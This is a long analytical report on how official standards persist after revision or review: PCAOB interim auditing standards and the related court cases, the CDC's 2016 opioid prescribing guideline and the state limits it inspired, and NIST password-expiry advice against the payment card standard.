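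None of the rules had an expiry date. The standards would apply during the review and keep their existing authority "unless and until" the Board superseded them. The Board had not decided whether any of them should become permanent. It promised to set a schedule for the review and then to keep, change or repeal each standard. But it gave no date for finishing, so a standard it never reached would stay in force.

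The interim rules also kept an existing limit on some quality control requirements, which applied only to members of an AICPA section for firms with public clients. The Board said that it might extend the requirements to other firms later. According to PCAOB's *Quality Control Standards*, several of these requirements, including one on continuing education, still apply only to firms that were members of the section. The Board is due to rescind them on December 15, 2026.

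### What the Board replaced

The Board has worked through the interim auditing standards one subject at a time. These are the main new or rewritten standards in the release history that makes up PCAOB's *Auditing Standards in Effect*:

| SEC approval | Subject |
|---|---|
| August 2004 | Audit documentation |
| July 2007 | Audits of a company's internal controls |
| December 2010 | Planning, risk and evidence (eight standards) |
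| December 2012 | Communications with audit committees |
| October 2014 | Dealings with related parties |
| October 2017 | The auditor's report |
| July 2019 | Accounting estimates and the use of specialists |
| August 2022 | Audits that involve more than one firm |
| December 2023 | Confirming a company's balances with third parties |
| August 2024 | General responsibilities of the auditor |

The Board was slow to replace the interim standards in the first thirteen years. Until a renumbering at the end of 2016, it had 48 interim sections and only 17 standards of its own, according to PCAOB's *Pre-Reorganized Auditing Standards and Interpretations*. The interim share has since fallen from nearly three-quarters to just over half.

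The 2024 standard, AS 1000, replaced four of the most basic interim standards, on the auditor's responsibilities, independence, training and professional care. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) describes how these had become outdated. They referred to American accounting principles, although the SEC also accepts some accounts prepared under international ones, and they did not mention audits of internal controls, which had become a regular part of the work. The Board also cut the time for assembling the final audit file from 45 days to 14, partly because auditors no longer work on paper.

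The count of 28 surviving standards comes from comparing the release history with the PCAOB list of standards in force in January 2026 and leaving out those the Board has rewritten. Whether a standard has been amended or rewritten is a matter of judgment. The Board never replaced the standard on fraud, for example, but changed it in eleven later releases, one of which mainly renumbered the standards. The standard on auditing recipients of government financial assistance has not changed since 2003 except in that renumbering. On December 15, 2026, one of the 28 is due to be repealed and another replaced.

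According to PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, a web page that the Board updated in November 2026, the remaining interim standards "continue to be in effect substantially in the form adopted". All five of the Board's current projects on standards concern them:

- On November 3, 2026, the Board proposed a change to the standard on letters that auditors write to the underwriters of a share or bond issue. The public can comment until January 4, 2027.
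- The staff are drafting a proposal on the interim ethics and independence standards, which overlap with the SEC's own rules. They expect the Board to consider it in early 2027.
- The staff are still planning projects on fraud, on illegal acts by clients, and on whether a company can stay in business.

### Why the review took so long

Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, complained that the Board had been "too slow" and that most of the interim standards remained after twenty years (Bramwell, 2022, *PCAOB ‘Up to the Task’ of Updating Standards, Tougher Enforcement*). The Board's chair, Erica Williams, replied the next day that its current projects would address more than half of those left. When she spoke, 35 interim auditing standards were in force, counted the same way as the 28 in force today. Nine of the 35, about a quarter, will no longer be in force by the end of 2026 if the December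 changes take effect. Her figure may also have included interim standards on other subjects, such as quality control.

One cause of delay is the amount of staff work involved. After the Board issued its first standard on internal controls in 2004, the staff had to trace its effects through nearly 1,000 pages of interim standards. According to a PCAOB statement, the new standard affected 48 paragraphs in 26 sections and entirely replaced two more sections.

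The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also made the interim standards much easier to adopt than to replace. The SEC could approve the whole set at once in 2003, but each replacement needs a public proposal, a Board vote and separate SEC approval. The Board took twenty years to propose AS 1000. It published the proposal in March 2023, received 28 comment letters and adopted the final text in May 2024. The SEC approved it about three months later, in August.

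The delay seems to have come mostly from the Board's choice of projects. It could act quickly on a subject it considered urgent, as when it issued its first standard on internal controls in 2004 and replaced it in 2007. The Accountant reported on an earlier agenda that included projects on analytical procedures, companies that outsource their bookkeeping and other services, and reviews of interim accounts. None of these is on the November 2026 agenda, and the interim standards on all three subjects remain. The Board says that it concentrates its resources where changes would do the most good and will consider more interim standards later. Its staff are also preparing guidance on subjects including digital assets and the use of what the Board calls "super intelligence" in accounting and auditing.

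The Board did not ask the public which standards it should work on until June 2026, and a revised agenda followed about three months later (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Updates Agendas for Standard Setting, Research, Rulemaking*).

The cost to audit firms is harder to trace, but it probably slows change too. A firm builds its manuals, software and training around the existing text, so adopting even a clearer standard costs money. The SEC approved a new quality control standard in September 2024, but the Board later postponed it. The postponement gave firms more time to prepare and kept the interim quality control standards from 2003 in effect until December 15, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), more than two years after the SEC approved their replacement.

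The Board defends many of the remaining interim standards despite their age. On a page about its review, the PCAOB says that the concepts in many of them "remain sound" and that some need only minor updates. AS 1000 supports this view, because when the Board finally reviewed its most basic standards, it reaffirmed their principles, including independence, skepticism and reasonable care.

A standard's age alone therefore doesn't show that it is inadequate, but the Board also acknowledges that other interim standards may need extensive changes or may no longer serve any purpose. Until the staff finish their analysis, outsiders can't easily tell which standards the Board has kept because they work and which it has not yet reviewed.

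The AICPA continued to revise its standards, which no longer govern audits of public companies. The Board is now considering whether to align its fraud standard with a newer AICPA one. Maine's copies of national medical guidelines could fall out of date in the same way.

### Auditing standards in claims against auditors

An outdated auditing standard can affect lawsuits because auditing standards are the usual measure of an auditor's care. Until AS 1000 replaced it, the interim standard on professional care required auditors to have "the degree of skill commonly possessed" by other auditors and to use it with "reasonable care and diligence". Auditing standards also record much of the professional custom that courts defer to. The parties to a lawsuit therefore usually dispute whether the auditor complied with the standards.

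Both kinds of evidence also matter in fraud cases. Quimbee's *United States v. Weiner* summarizes the trial of accountants whose client had published false financial statements. Witnesses testified that the accountants had not checked internal controls or followed the standards for confirming accounts. The judge told the jurors they could consider compliance with accepted standards when deciding whether the accountants had acted knowingly and willfully, and the jury convicted them.

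Some courts have treated compliance as close to a complete answer. In *SEC v. Seaboard Corp.* (1982), the federal appeals court for the western states wrote that an accountant has "no duty beyond compliance" with accepted standards to ensure that a client is honest. The passage, which the case-law site Syfert quotes, relied on the court's 1979 decision in *SEC v. Arthur Young & Co.*

*United States v. Simon*, which the Second Circuit decided in 1969, shows where that defense can fail. Continental Vending Machine Corporation had lent about $3.5 million to an affiliate, Valley, which had lent roughly the same amount to Continental's president, Harold Roth. Roth had used the two companies to finance his stock market dealings and could not repay Valley. Three accountants at Lybrand, Ross Bros. & Montgomery knew about Roth's borrowing when they certified Continental's 1962 accounts.

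A footnote to the accounts described Valley's debt as secured by "certain marketable securities". It did not mention that Roth had received the money, or that about 80 percent of the securities were Continental's own stock and bonds. If Continental failed, the security would be nearly worthless. The company mailed the accounts on February 20, 1963. Five days later the securities, which the auditors had valued at $2,978,000, were worth $395,000, and Continental soon went bankrupt.

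At the accountants' criminal trial, eight leading members of the profession testified that accepted accounting principles and auditing standards did not require the auditors to disclose Roth's borrowing or the makeup of the securities. The defense asked the judge to tell the jury that it could convict only if the accountants had willfully departed from accepted standards, but he refused. He told the jurors to ask whether the accounts as a whole fairly presented the company's position and, if they did not, whether the accountants had acted in good faith. He said that compliance with accepted standards could be very persuasive on both points but was not necessarily conclusive.

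The jury convicted all three, and the appeals court affirmed. Friendly (1969), in *United States of America, Appellee, v. Carl J. Simon*, conceded that the government's experts hardly compared with the defense's in experience or eminence. But he reasoned that accepted principles set out what an accountant should do in "the usual case", where there is no reason to doubt that the company is run honestly. Auditors who discover that the president is looting it must disclose the looting, unless someone has corrected the wrong and taken steps to prevent another. Otherwise, he wrote, the public's reliance on an auditor's certificate would be "a snare and a delusion".

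*Simon* is weaker authority in a negligence claim than it may appear. The prosecution had to prove that the accountants knew the accounts were false and meant to mislead, not just that they were careless. The defense experts had relied on professional judgment, without pointing to a specific rule that allowed the omissions. Friendly expressly limited his reasoning to that situation, so an auditor who followed a precise instruction might have a better defense.

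The western court's statement is compatible with *Simon* if it concerns only how hard an auditor must look for dishonesty, because the auditors in *Simon* had already found it. Friendly agreed that an auditor does not ordinarily have to investigate what an affiliate did with a loan.

The distinction matters for the interim standards that remain because the 2003 texts on fraud, illegal acts and a company's ability to stay in business, with their later amendments, cover subjects likely to come up after a company collapses. An investor who could prove that the auditor knew of a fraud could use *Simon* to argue that compliance is not enough. It would be more difficult to argue only that the auditor should have looked harder, because the auditor could point to a binding standard that the Board had left in force. The Board's plans to revise that standard would not change what it required at the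 time of the audit.

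## The 2016 opioid prescribing guideline

In March 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published a guideline on prescribing opioid painkillers. It had no legal force, unlike the interim auditing standards, which bound audit firms from the start. Within a few years, legislatures, insurers, pharmacies and medical boards had adopted fixed limits similar to the figures in the guideline. The guideline's authors warned against rigid limits in 2019, and CDC removed the figures from its main recommendations in 2022, but it had no power to remove them from other institutions' rules.

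### What CDC recommended

Opioids such as oxycodone relieve pain but can cause addiction and fatal overdoses. *CDC Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Chronic Pain* (Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, 2016) reported that more than 165,000 people in the United States died from overdoses related to these medicines between 1999 and 2014. Its twelve recommendations were for family doctors and other primary care clinicians treating adults whose pain had lasted more than three months, except in active cancer treatment, palliative care and end-of-life care. The guideline described the recommendations as "voluntary, rather than prescriptive standards".

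The dosage recommendation used morphine milligram equivalents (MME), which express a dose of any opioid as a comparable amount of morphine. Oxycodone counts as one and a half times as strong as morphine, so 60 milligrams a day is 90 MME. CDC advised doctors to reassess the benefits and risks before raising a dose to 50 MME a day or more, and to avoid raising it to 90 or more or "carefully justify" doing so. If a patient was already taking 90 MME or more, CDC advised the doctor to offer to help reduce the dose, and to go slowly if the patient agreed.

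CDC also gave advice on acute pain, which starts suddenly and has a temporary cause, because long-term opioid use often begins with treatment for it. It wrote that three days of opioids or less would "often be sufficient" and that more than seven would "rarely be needed". It left pain after surgery to other guidelines.

CDC acknowledged that the evidence was weak. It graded the evidence for each recommendation from type 1, the strongest, to type 4. The dosage advice had type 3 evidence, which gives limited confidence in the estimated effect, and the advice on acute pain had type 4, which gives very little. CDC still put both in category A, meaning that most patients should receive the recommended care. Its grading method allows a strong recommendation on weak evidence if the advantages greatly outweigh the disadvantages.

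Studies had found that patients taking 50 to 99 morphine milligram equivalents (MME) a day had 1.9 to 4.6 times the overdose risk of those taking less than 20. The risk rose gradually with dose, and the experts CDC consulted could not identify a single safe threshold, so the agency had to choose its own cutoffs. Some experts also thought that even seven days of opioids was too long for most acute pain. CDC promised to revisit the guideline as evidence improved, but set no date.

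### How the figures became limits

States regulate medical practice, so a legislature could give CDC's figures the legal force that CDC could not. In April 2018 Arizona capped many opioid prescriptions at 90 MME a day, a dose CDC had asked doctors to justify, and limited first prescriptions to five days, with exceptions for cancer and palliative care, among others. North Carolina had introduced a five-day limit on first prescriptions that January. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* connects the spread of such laws to CDC's sentence about three and seven days.

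Some state limits predated the CDC guideline. Massachusetts' seven-day law took effect on March 14, 2016, the day before CDC posted the guideline, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Laws Limiting the Prescribing or Dispensing of Opioids* (2021). Missouri's 30-day limit on some prescriptions dates from before 1989.

Medical boards, which license and discipline doctors, wrote their own rules. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Report to Congress on Opioid Prescribing Limitations* cites Ohio, where the State Medical Board limited an adult's first prescription for acute pain to seven days. Alabama had no law limiting prescriptions, but its dental board required dentists to check the state's prescription database before prescribing more than seven days' supply or more than 50 morphine milligram equivalents (MME) a day.

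By 2018, most state agencies running Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, reported that they had implemented the guideline in at least part of their programs (Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, *No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing*). Less is known about private insurers. *Commercial and public payer opioid analgesic prescribing policies* (Arfken and Lehr, 2021) notes that most of the evidence on insurers' own restrictions had been doctors' anecdotes.

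CDC later wrote that many insurers, pharmacies and pharmacy benefit managers (which run drug coverage for insurers) had adopted limits similar to the states' seven-day laws. The Minnesota Medical Association complains in *CDC Issues Updated Recommendations on Prescribing Opioids for Pain* that some payers and pharmacies had used the guideline to set "hard practice standards" that forced patients to reduce their doses.

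Most of the evidence about prosecutors concerns doctors' fear of them. In *New Illinois Law Gives Doctors Freedom to Prescribe Opioids Without Dosage Limits*, Lindell quotes the Illinois State Medical Society as saying that many doctors had become reluctant to prescribe because they might face criminal charges or lose their licenses. The doctors worried that law enforcement would see them as "pill pushers" without realizing that the 2016 text was out of date. The society did not cite a prosecution based on the guideline. But a doctor who expects an investigation may treat a published figure as a limit even if no prosecutor ever uses it, just as some doctors practice defensively because of malpractice claims.

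CDC wanted institutions to act on its guideline, but not to apply the figures without exceptions. In the guideline, it proposed to identify ways for insurers and pharmacy benefit managers to promote safer prescribing. According to *Changes in Initial Opioid Prescribing Practices*, CDC also helped states, insurers and health systems design measures based on the guideline.

### Counting the limits

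Estimates of how far the limits spread differ because researchers counted different things. *An Examination of State and Federal Opioid Analgesic and Continuing Education Policies* (Duensing, Twillman and colleagues, 2020) counted policies, including statutes, regulations and nonbinding guidelines. The Food and Drug Administration had asked opioid manufacturers for the information, and four of the seven authors worked for drug companies. Other researchers counted states. Route Fifty's *States Likely to Resist CDC Proposal Easing Opioid Access* (2022) gives a later total.

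| Date | What was counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | New federal and state policies on opioids | 527 | Duensing and colleagues |
| 2016–2018 | Those that limited prescribing | 170 | Duensing and colleagues |
| 2016–2018 | Additional policies that referred to or incorporated the CDC guideline | 35 | Duensing and colleagues |
| End of 2019 | States with limits in statutes or regulations | 39, up from 10 in 2016 | Network for Public Health Law |
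| End of 2019 | States that limited the dosage | 14 | Network for Public Health Law |
| April 2020 | States with limits in statutes | At least 33 | Department of Health and Human Services |
| March 2022 | States with laws limiting the length of first prescriptions | 40 | Route Fifty |

The 170 policies may not have come from the guideline, and the 35 that named it may not have set limits of their own. The timing of the limits and the number of days they allowed are better evidence of CDC's influence. The number of states with limits nearly quadrupled in under four years, and seven days was by far the most common maximum.

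The totals also include many laws that were flexible or narrow. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2022) found that 22 states let practitioners use their professional judgment to exceed a limit, and that 25 restricted first prescriptions or first prescriptions for acute pain. The restrictions on first prescriptions did not directly affect patients who had taken opioids for years.

### What happened to prescribing

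Opioid prescribing in the United States peaked in 2012, four years before the guideline, so a simple comparison of the years before and after 2016 would give CDC credit for a decline that had already begun. Lyu, Guy and colleagues (2023), in *State-to-State Variation in Opioid Dispensing Changes*, dealt with this by comparing the speed of the decline. Several of them worked for CDC. They used monthly pharmacy data from 2012 to 2018 and fitted this model, known as an interrupted time series:

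Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Gₜ + β₃tGₜ + εₜ

Here Yₜ is the amount dispensed in month t, and Gₜ is 0 before the guideline and 1 after it. β₁ is the monthly change under the old trend, and β₃ is how much that monthly change shifted after March 2016. β₂ allows the level to jump when the guideline appeared, and εₜ is the variation that the model does not explain. The national decline sped up on all four measures:

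| Monthly measure | Level in early 2012 | Monthly fall before the guideline | Monthly fall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All opioid prescriptions per 100,000 people | About 7,000 | 23.2 | 49.0 |
| Prescriptions of 90 MME a day or more, per 100,000 | About 700 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Long-acting opioid prescriptions per 100,000 | About 600 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| MME per person | 62.2 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

For all prescriptions, the monthly rate fell each month by about 26 per 100,000 people more than under the old trend. By December 2018, after 33 months, the rate was roughly 850 per 100,000 below that trend, not counting any immediate jump. The trend shifted significantly in 47 states and the District of Columbia, but not in Kentucky, Oklahoma or Texas.

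The model shows when the trend changed but not why, because every state received the guideline at the same time, leaving no states without it for comparison. Congress gave states money to fight the opioid crisis in December 2016, prescription databases were spreading, and dozens of states were passing limits. Lyu and colleagues accept that the guideline may not be the only cause. It may also have worked partly through the new laws, in which case their effects overlap.

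States adopted their limits at different times, which makes the laws' effects easier to test. In *Changes in Postpartum Opioid Prescribing After Implementation of State Opioid Prescribing Limits*, Fry, Jeffery and colleagues (2024) studied about 1.6 million births covered by private insurance between 2014 and 2021. They compared changes in 36 states that adopted limits with changes in states that had none at the time. They found no statistically significant effect. The share of prescriptions longer than seven days, which most of the laws targeted, fell by 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

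Their estimate for dosage, a fall of 149 MME per birth, is much less informative because the margin of error ran from a fall of 658 to a rise of 361, and the average birth involved only 311. Studies of other patients have also mostly found small or insignificant effects, although limits did shorten prescriptions after surgery, and one study of Medicaid patients found considerable reductions where doctors had more discretion.

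Opioid prescribing after childbirth fell substantially both in states with limits and in states without them, so the decline seems to have come more from changes that reached doctors everywhere, possibly including the guideline, than from the laws that copied its figures.

### Patients who lost treatment

In June 2019, Dowell and colleagues, who had written the guideline, welcomed its rapid adoption in the *New England Journal of Medicine* but warned that some policies claiming to follow it went well beyond it. Insurers and doctors had used the advice against raising a dose to 90 MME as a reason to stop coverage or treatment for patients already above that level. Others had applied the figures to people with cancer or sickle cell disease, to patients recovering from surgery, and to medicines for addiction.

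A person who has taken opioids for years is physically dependent on them. A sudden cut can cause withdrawal, severe pain and psychological distress, and some patients look for other sources of the drug. Dowell and colleagues wrote that a long-term patient might need to reduce the dose as slowly as 10 percent a month, but admitted that researchers knew little about the benefits and harms of reducing high doses in people who depended on them. A former chair of the American Psychiatric Association's addiction council called their article a corrective to an overreaction that had harmed "legacy patients".

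Good data on these harms came late. The Department of Health and Human Services reviewed 29 studies of prescribing limits and guidelines published from 2013 to 2019. Only twelve measured what happened to patients. Most of those found no change or a modest improvement, and one found slightly more pain after surgery. None examined suicidal thoughts, although patients and others had described such cases at public meetings. Lyu and colleagues cite later research showing that rapid dose reductions became more common after the guideline appeared.

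Gary Franklin, medical director of Washington state's workers' compensation agency, defended the limits. He had helped bring in the state's restrictions in 2017, and told Route Fifty that they had made "quite a dent" in painkiller use and that relaxing the rules would "wreak havoc on states". Nationally, opioid dispensing did fall by nearly half, from 81 prescriptions per 100 people in 2012 to 43 in 2020.

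Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different patients. Someone who never starts taking opioids for a sprained back avoids the risk of addiction, but a sudden cut can harm a patient who has taken a high dose for ten years. Franklin's claim is stronger for the whole campaign against overprescribing than for the legal limits, because most studies of the limits have found little effect. Long-term patients were also probably harmed less by laws on first prescriptions than by dosage caps, refusals by insurers and pharmacies, and doctors' fear of investigation.

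### The 2022 revision

CDC published a draft revision in February 2022 and the final version, *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain*, that November. In it, Dowell, Ragan and colleagues (2022) wrote that misapplication of the 2016 text had contributed to untreated pain, withdrawal, overdose and suicidal behavior. They told health systems, pharmacies, insurers and governments not to apply the new recommendations as "inflexible standards of care".

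The CDC also designed the 2022 guideline to be harder to copy. Its main recommendations generally contain no doses or durations. Where the 2016 version named 90 MME, the 2022 version advises doctors not to raise a dose beyond the level where further increases are likely to bring diminishing benefits relative to the risks. The explanation below each recommendation gives more specific considerations.

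CDC received about 5,500 public comments on the draft, which show the drawback of this approach. Some people feared that specific figures would end up in rigid laws again, while others feared that without them doctors would have too little practical advice. A busy family doctor may find a number more useful than a principle, but so may a legislature, and legislators can read any number published for doctors.

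People continued to misunderstand the dosage figures in the 2016 guideline after CDC removed them. *2016 vs 2022 CDC Practice Guidelines*, from the Texas Department of State Health Services, describes the 2016 version as suggesting a "strict upper limit" of 90 MME a day, although CDC had allowed doctors to exceed that dose with careful justification.

### Which rules changed

Some states loosened their rules, two of them before the revision was final:

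- In 2021 Rhode Island allowed doctors treating chronic or intractable pain to prescribe without regard to CDC's guidelines.
- In April 2022 Arizona kept its cap of 90 MME but added an exception for some prescriptions of up to 14 days for chronic intractable pain, according to ADEA (2022), the American Dental Education Association.
- In May 2023 Colorado barred regulators from disciplining a doctor who treats chronic pain in good faith solely for exceeding a dosage threshold. Doctors do not have to reduce a stable patient's dose just to meet one.
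- Illinois later provided that specific MME guidelines may not predetermine how doctors prescribe controlled drugs, how pharmacists dispense them or how insurers pay for them.

The Colorado and Illinois laws matter partly because they limit the rules private companies can set. Colorado prohibits pharmacies, insurers and pharmacy benefit managers from requiring a pharmacist to refuse a prescription solely because it exceeds an MME threshold. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praised the law for freeing doctors but objected to the state dictating private companies' policies. Illinois had no dosage cap in its statutes at the end of 2019, so its law probably changed more for insurers and pharmacies than for the state itself. Legislators thought these bans were necessary, which suggests that some companies had not dropped the thresholds on their own.

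Other states did not follow. In 2021, two years after the 2019 warning, North Dakota added a seven-day limit and a cap of 90 MME a day for patients in its workers' compensation program. When CDC released its draft revision, Route Fifty found that most states had left their original restrictions intact. After the final version came out, the Texas Medical Association's *Taking the Pain out of Prescribing Opioids* still listed Texas among the states that limit first prescriptions, with a maximum of ten days. The American College of Emergency Physicians' *State Legislative Issues*, compiled around the 2024 legislative sessions, includes New Jersey's five-day limit, in force since 2017.

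### Why the limits outlasted the guideline

The limits have stayed in place partly because legislatures, insurers and pharmacies copied them into their own laws and rules. As with Maine's medical guidelines, revising the original did not change the copies. To undo the limits, dozens of legislatures would have to pass new laws, and every insurer or pharmacy with its own rule would have to amend it. Bobby Mukkamala, who chaired the American Medical Association's board, told Route Fifty that the old language "became gospel" once it reached states, insurers and health systems. His association wanted the laws repealed but expected a "heavy lift".

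Politics is another cause. Legislators had worked hard to pass the limits, overdose deaths were still high, and a vote to relax the limits could look like a vote for more opioids. Some experts also thought CDC was wrong to retreat. Andrew Kolodny, a Brandeis University researcher who has long favored tighter prescribing, praised CDC's review of the evidence but said its new recommendations did not match that evidence. A patient at the pharmacy counter can't tell whether a state has chosen to keep its limit because it agrees with Kolodny or has kept it only because nobody has looked at it since 2017.

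A clause like Ohio's, which refers to the current version of a text, would in effect have ended the limit in November 2022, because CDC's current version no longer has a figure in its main recommendations for a state to enforce. That result is close to what CDC wanted, but it would have alarmed officials like Franklin.

An expiry date is a simpler safeguard because the legislature must decide again whether to keep the law, regardless of what the guideline's issuer does. Montana's seven-day limit, which took effect in October 2019, was set to expire on June 30, 2025.

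## Password rules, security audits and insurance

Legislatures wrote many of the opioid limits into law, but official advice can also harden through private contracts, audits and insurance. For years, many organizations made employees change passwords every few months. NIST advised against this in 2017, yet the payment card industry still requires changes every 90 days on some systems, and security auditors still check for them. Insurers can also make a recommended precaution a condition of coverage. They have done this with cyberattack insurance, but in 2026 several large American insurers were removing coverage of AI risks from their ordinary policies.

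### What NIST recommended in 2004

NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, first published in June 2004, advised federal agencies on how to check the identity of people logging in to their systems. Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, wrote its eight-page appendix on passwords. The appendix estimates how many guesses an attacker would need, so that agencies could decide how long passwords should be and how many failed attempts to allow.

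The appendix measures a password's strength in bits of entropy. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities an attacker must consider. A password of *l* characters, chosen at random from an alphabet of *b* characters, has an entropy of

H = log₂(bˡ).

Eight characters chosen at random from the 94 on a keyboard have about 52 bits. People choose more predictable passwords, so Burr started from estimates of how predictable ordinary English is. He gave the first character 4 bits and the next seven 2 bits each, for a total of 18. He added 6 bits if the system required capitals and non-alphabetic characters, and up to 6 more if it rejected common words. An eight-character password that met both rules had an estimated 30 bits.

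At the second-lowest of its four security levels, NIST wanted an attacker who knew only the username to have at most one chance in 2¹⁴, or 16,384, of guessing the password during its life. A system with 30-bit passwords could therefore allow 2³⁰ ÷ 2¹⁴ = 2¹⁶ guesses, or about 65,000. In one example in the appendix, a system locks an account for a day after six failures, and users change their passwords every two years. An attacker would get 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 guesses in those two years, and would need about thirty years to reach the limit.

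This calculation does not support changing passwords every 90 days, and the appendix does not recommend it. In another example, users with randomly assigned passwords change them every ten years.

Burr warned readers that his method was only a "very rough rule of thumb", because NIST had little data on the passwords people chose. He expected users to satisfy character rules in the easiest way, by capitalizing the first letter or replacing an *s* with a dollar sign. He also feared that stricter rules would make them write their passwords down. The appendix therefore let agencies accept long phrases, or score each password and accept any that was strong enough.

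Journalists later described the advice as stricter than it was. Reilly (2017), in *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong*, said the appendix recommended changing passwords every 90 days. Burr, by then retired, had just told the *Wall Street Journal*, "Much of what I did I now regret." According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, he had looked for data to support his advice but found none, and he was under pressure to finish.

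The appendix encouraged rules on special characters by giving them a bonus of 6 bits, but its link to the 90-day rule is much weaker. Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies*, describe 90 days as a common compromise. People thought it was short enough to replace a password before an attacker could guess it, but long enough for users to tolerate.

### The reversal and the payment card standard

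NIST rewrote its guideline in June 2017. The new version advised organizations to make people change a password only if there was evidence that someone had compromised it, rather than periodically. Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London, noted that the new version largely followed British government guidance from 2015.

Researchers had found that many people who must change a password just modify the old one, so a thief who has the old password can often guess the new one. Thieves may also act long before a password expires. Gerlitz and colleagues cite a study in which attackers used half of the stolen logins within twelve hours.

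In 2017 NIST wrote that organizations "should not" require periodic password changes, which in its usage discourages the practice without prohibiting it. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) changed this to "shall not", so an organization that requires periodic changes no longer conforms. The 2025 edition also prohibits rules that make users mix types of characters. Instead, it sets a minimum length, which is fifteen characters if the password is the only safeguard, and bars users from choosing passwords on a list of common or stolen ones. A private company can still ignore the guidelines unless a law or contract requires it to follow them.

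The card industry required password changes at a fixed interval from the start. Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004), published six months after NIST's original guideline, required staff at businesses that stored, processed or transmitted card data to change their passwords at least every 90 days. Passwords had to have at least seven characters, including both letters and numbers. The password requirements do not cite NIST, so the 90-day rule may not be based on Burr's appendix.

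NIST's reversal did not immediately change the card rule. In December 2017, Bartels (2017), in *PCI Requirement 8.2.4*, an article for the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, told companies that they still had to change passwords every 90 days and described that interval as best practice. The requirements have since moved closer together, but they still differ:

| Date | NIST | Payment card standard |
|---|---|---|
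| 2004 | No fixed interval in the password appendix | Change at least every 90 days |
| 2017 | Periodic changes discouraged | Change at least every 90 days |
| 2025–2026 | Periodic changes prohibited for organizations that conform | Change at least every 90 days, or monitor accounts continuously, where a password is the only safeguard |

The PCI Security Standards Council, the industry body that now maintains the card standard, has narrowed the rule considerably. WithPCI's *If passwords/passphrases are used as the only authentication factor for user access* reproduces the current requirement. A company can avoid changing passwords every 90 days if its software continuously assesses each account, using information such as location and access times, and grants or refuses access in real time. The rule is also not intended for accounts on checkout terminals that can reach only one card number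 at a time.

The PCI Security Standards Council confirms in its FAQ that the 90-day rule also does not apply to systems that use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The card standard already requires multi-factor authentication for all access to the systems that hold card data. In the same FAQ, the Council says companies can still use passwords alone on some systems outside that area.

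A company can therefore satisfy both NIST and the Council by adding a second factor or continuous monitoring. If it can't afford either measure, it has to choose whether to follow NIST or the Council on any system where the card rule applies.

The Council still argues that periodic changes give an attacker less time to crack a password or use a stolen one. The argument is reasonable for a company with no other way to detect a theft, but weaker if employees change only the last digit of a password. According to its blog, the Council invited comments on the current standard between June 3 and July 20, 2026. The blog's latest post was Malone (2026), *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*.

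### How long expiry rules lasted in German companies

German surveys give some idea of how quickly companies respond to such a reversal. In early 2020, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) withdrew its advice to change passwords regularly. Gerlitz and colleagues surveyed companies through the BSI's newsletter in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and compared the answers with those from a 2019 survey. The share of companies that made employees change passwords regularly fell from 72 percent in 2019 to 45 percent in 2023.

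The real decline was probably larger, because the researchers added a direct question about password expiry in 2023. On the open question in both surveys, the share fell from 72 to 35 percent. A third of the companies required changes every 90 days in 2019, but only 6 percent did in 2023.

The surveys were small, covering 54 companies in 2019 and 80 in 2023, and did not follow the same companies over time. The respondents were readers of a government security newsletter, so companies in general may have answered differently. Even among these readers, a quarter did not know about the new advice eight months after the BSI published it.

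Some of the companies that kept password expiry may have been following the new advice, because the BSI still allowed regular changes where a company could not set up other ways to detect compromised passwords. Of the 66 participants who answered a question about detection, 25 said their companies used no technical checks.

Thirty-six participants explained in 2023 why their companies still used password expiry. The most common reason, given by 17, was that it improved security. Outside pressure also mattered. Five participants cited official requirements and three cited their customers, while four cited their chief executive or internal policies. One participant whose company was abolishing expiry wrote, "The auditor still has to be convinced."

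Audits can also help spread revised guidance. Companies can use the BSI's advice to obtain an international security certificate, which lasts three years and involves yearly audits. Gerlitz and colleagues therefore expected certified companies to adopt changes within three years.

### Why auditors preserve checkable rules

A security auditor compares a company's systems with a list of requirements. For the card standard's password rule, the auditor checks the settings on a sample of systems to see whether passwords expire within 90 days. Two auditors would rarely disagree about the result, but they could easily disagree about whether a company would notice a stolen password quickly enough.

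A company can depart from the 90-day rule in several ways, but it must be ready to justify each one:

- If the company uses multi-factor authentication throughout, the assessor can mark the rule "not applicable" but must confirm and document the reason.
- If a technical or business constraint prevents the company from following the rule, it can propose another safeguard, known as a compensating control.
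- If the company simply prefers another method, it can use what the Council calls the customized approach. It must show that its method achieves the rule's purpose, which is to stop anyone from using a stolen password indefinitely without detection.

*PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* (PCI Security Standards Council, June 2026) recommends the customized approach only for companies with strong risk management. If a company's documents are incomplete, the assessor may be unable to approve its method. An assessor who helped design the method cannot assess it, so the company may need to pay someone else for advice.

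Keeping the old rule requires no such explanation. Employees share the burden of thinking of new passwords, whereas a security manager may have to answer for a failed audit. A manager who thinks the rule is useless may therefore still keep it.

Microsoft changed its password advice partly because of this problem. It publishes a "baseline" of recommended Windows settings, which it also intends as guidance for auditors. The baseline had called for companies to make passwords expire after 90 days, and later after 60. Microsoft's *Security baseline (FINAL) for Windows 10 v1903 and Windows Server v1903*, from May 2019, removed the expiration setting.

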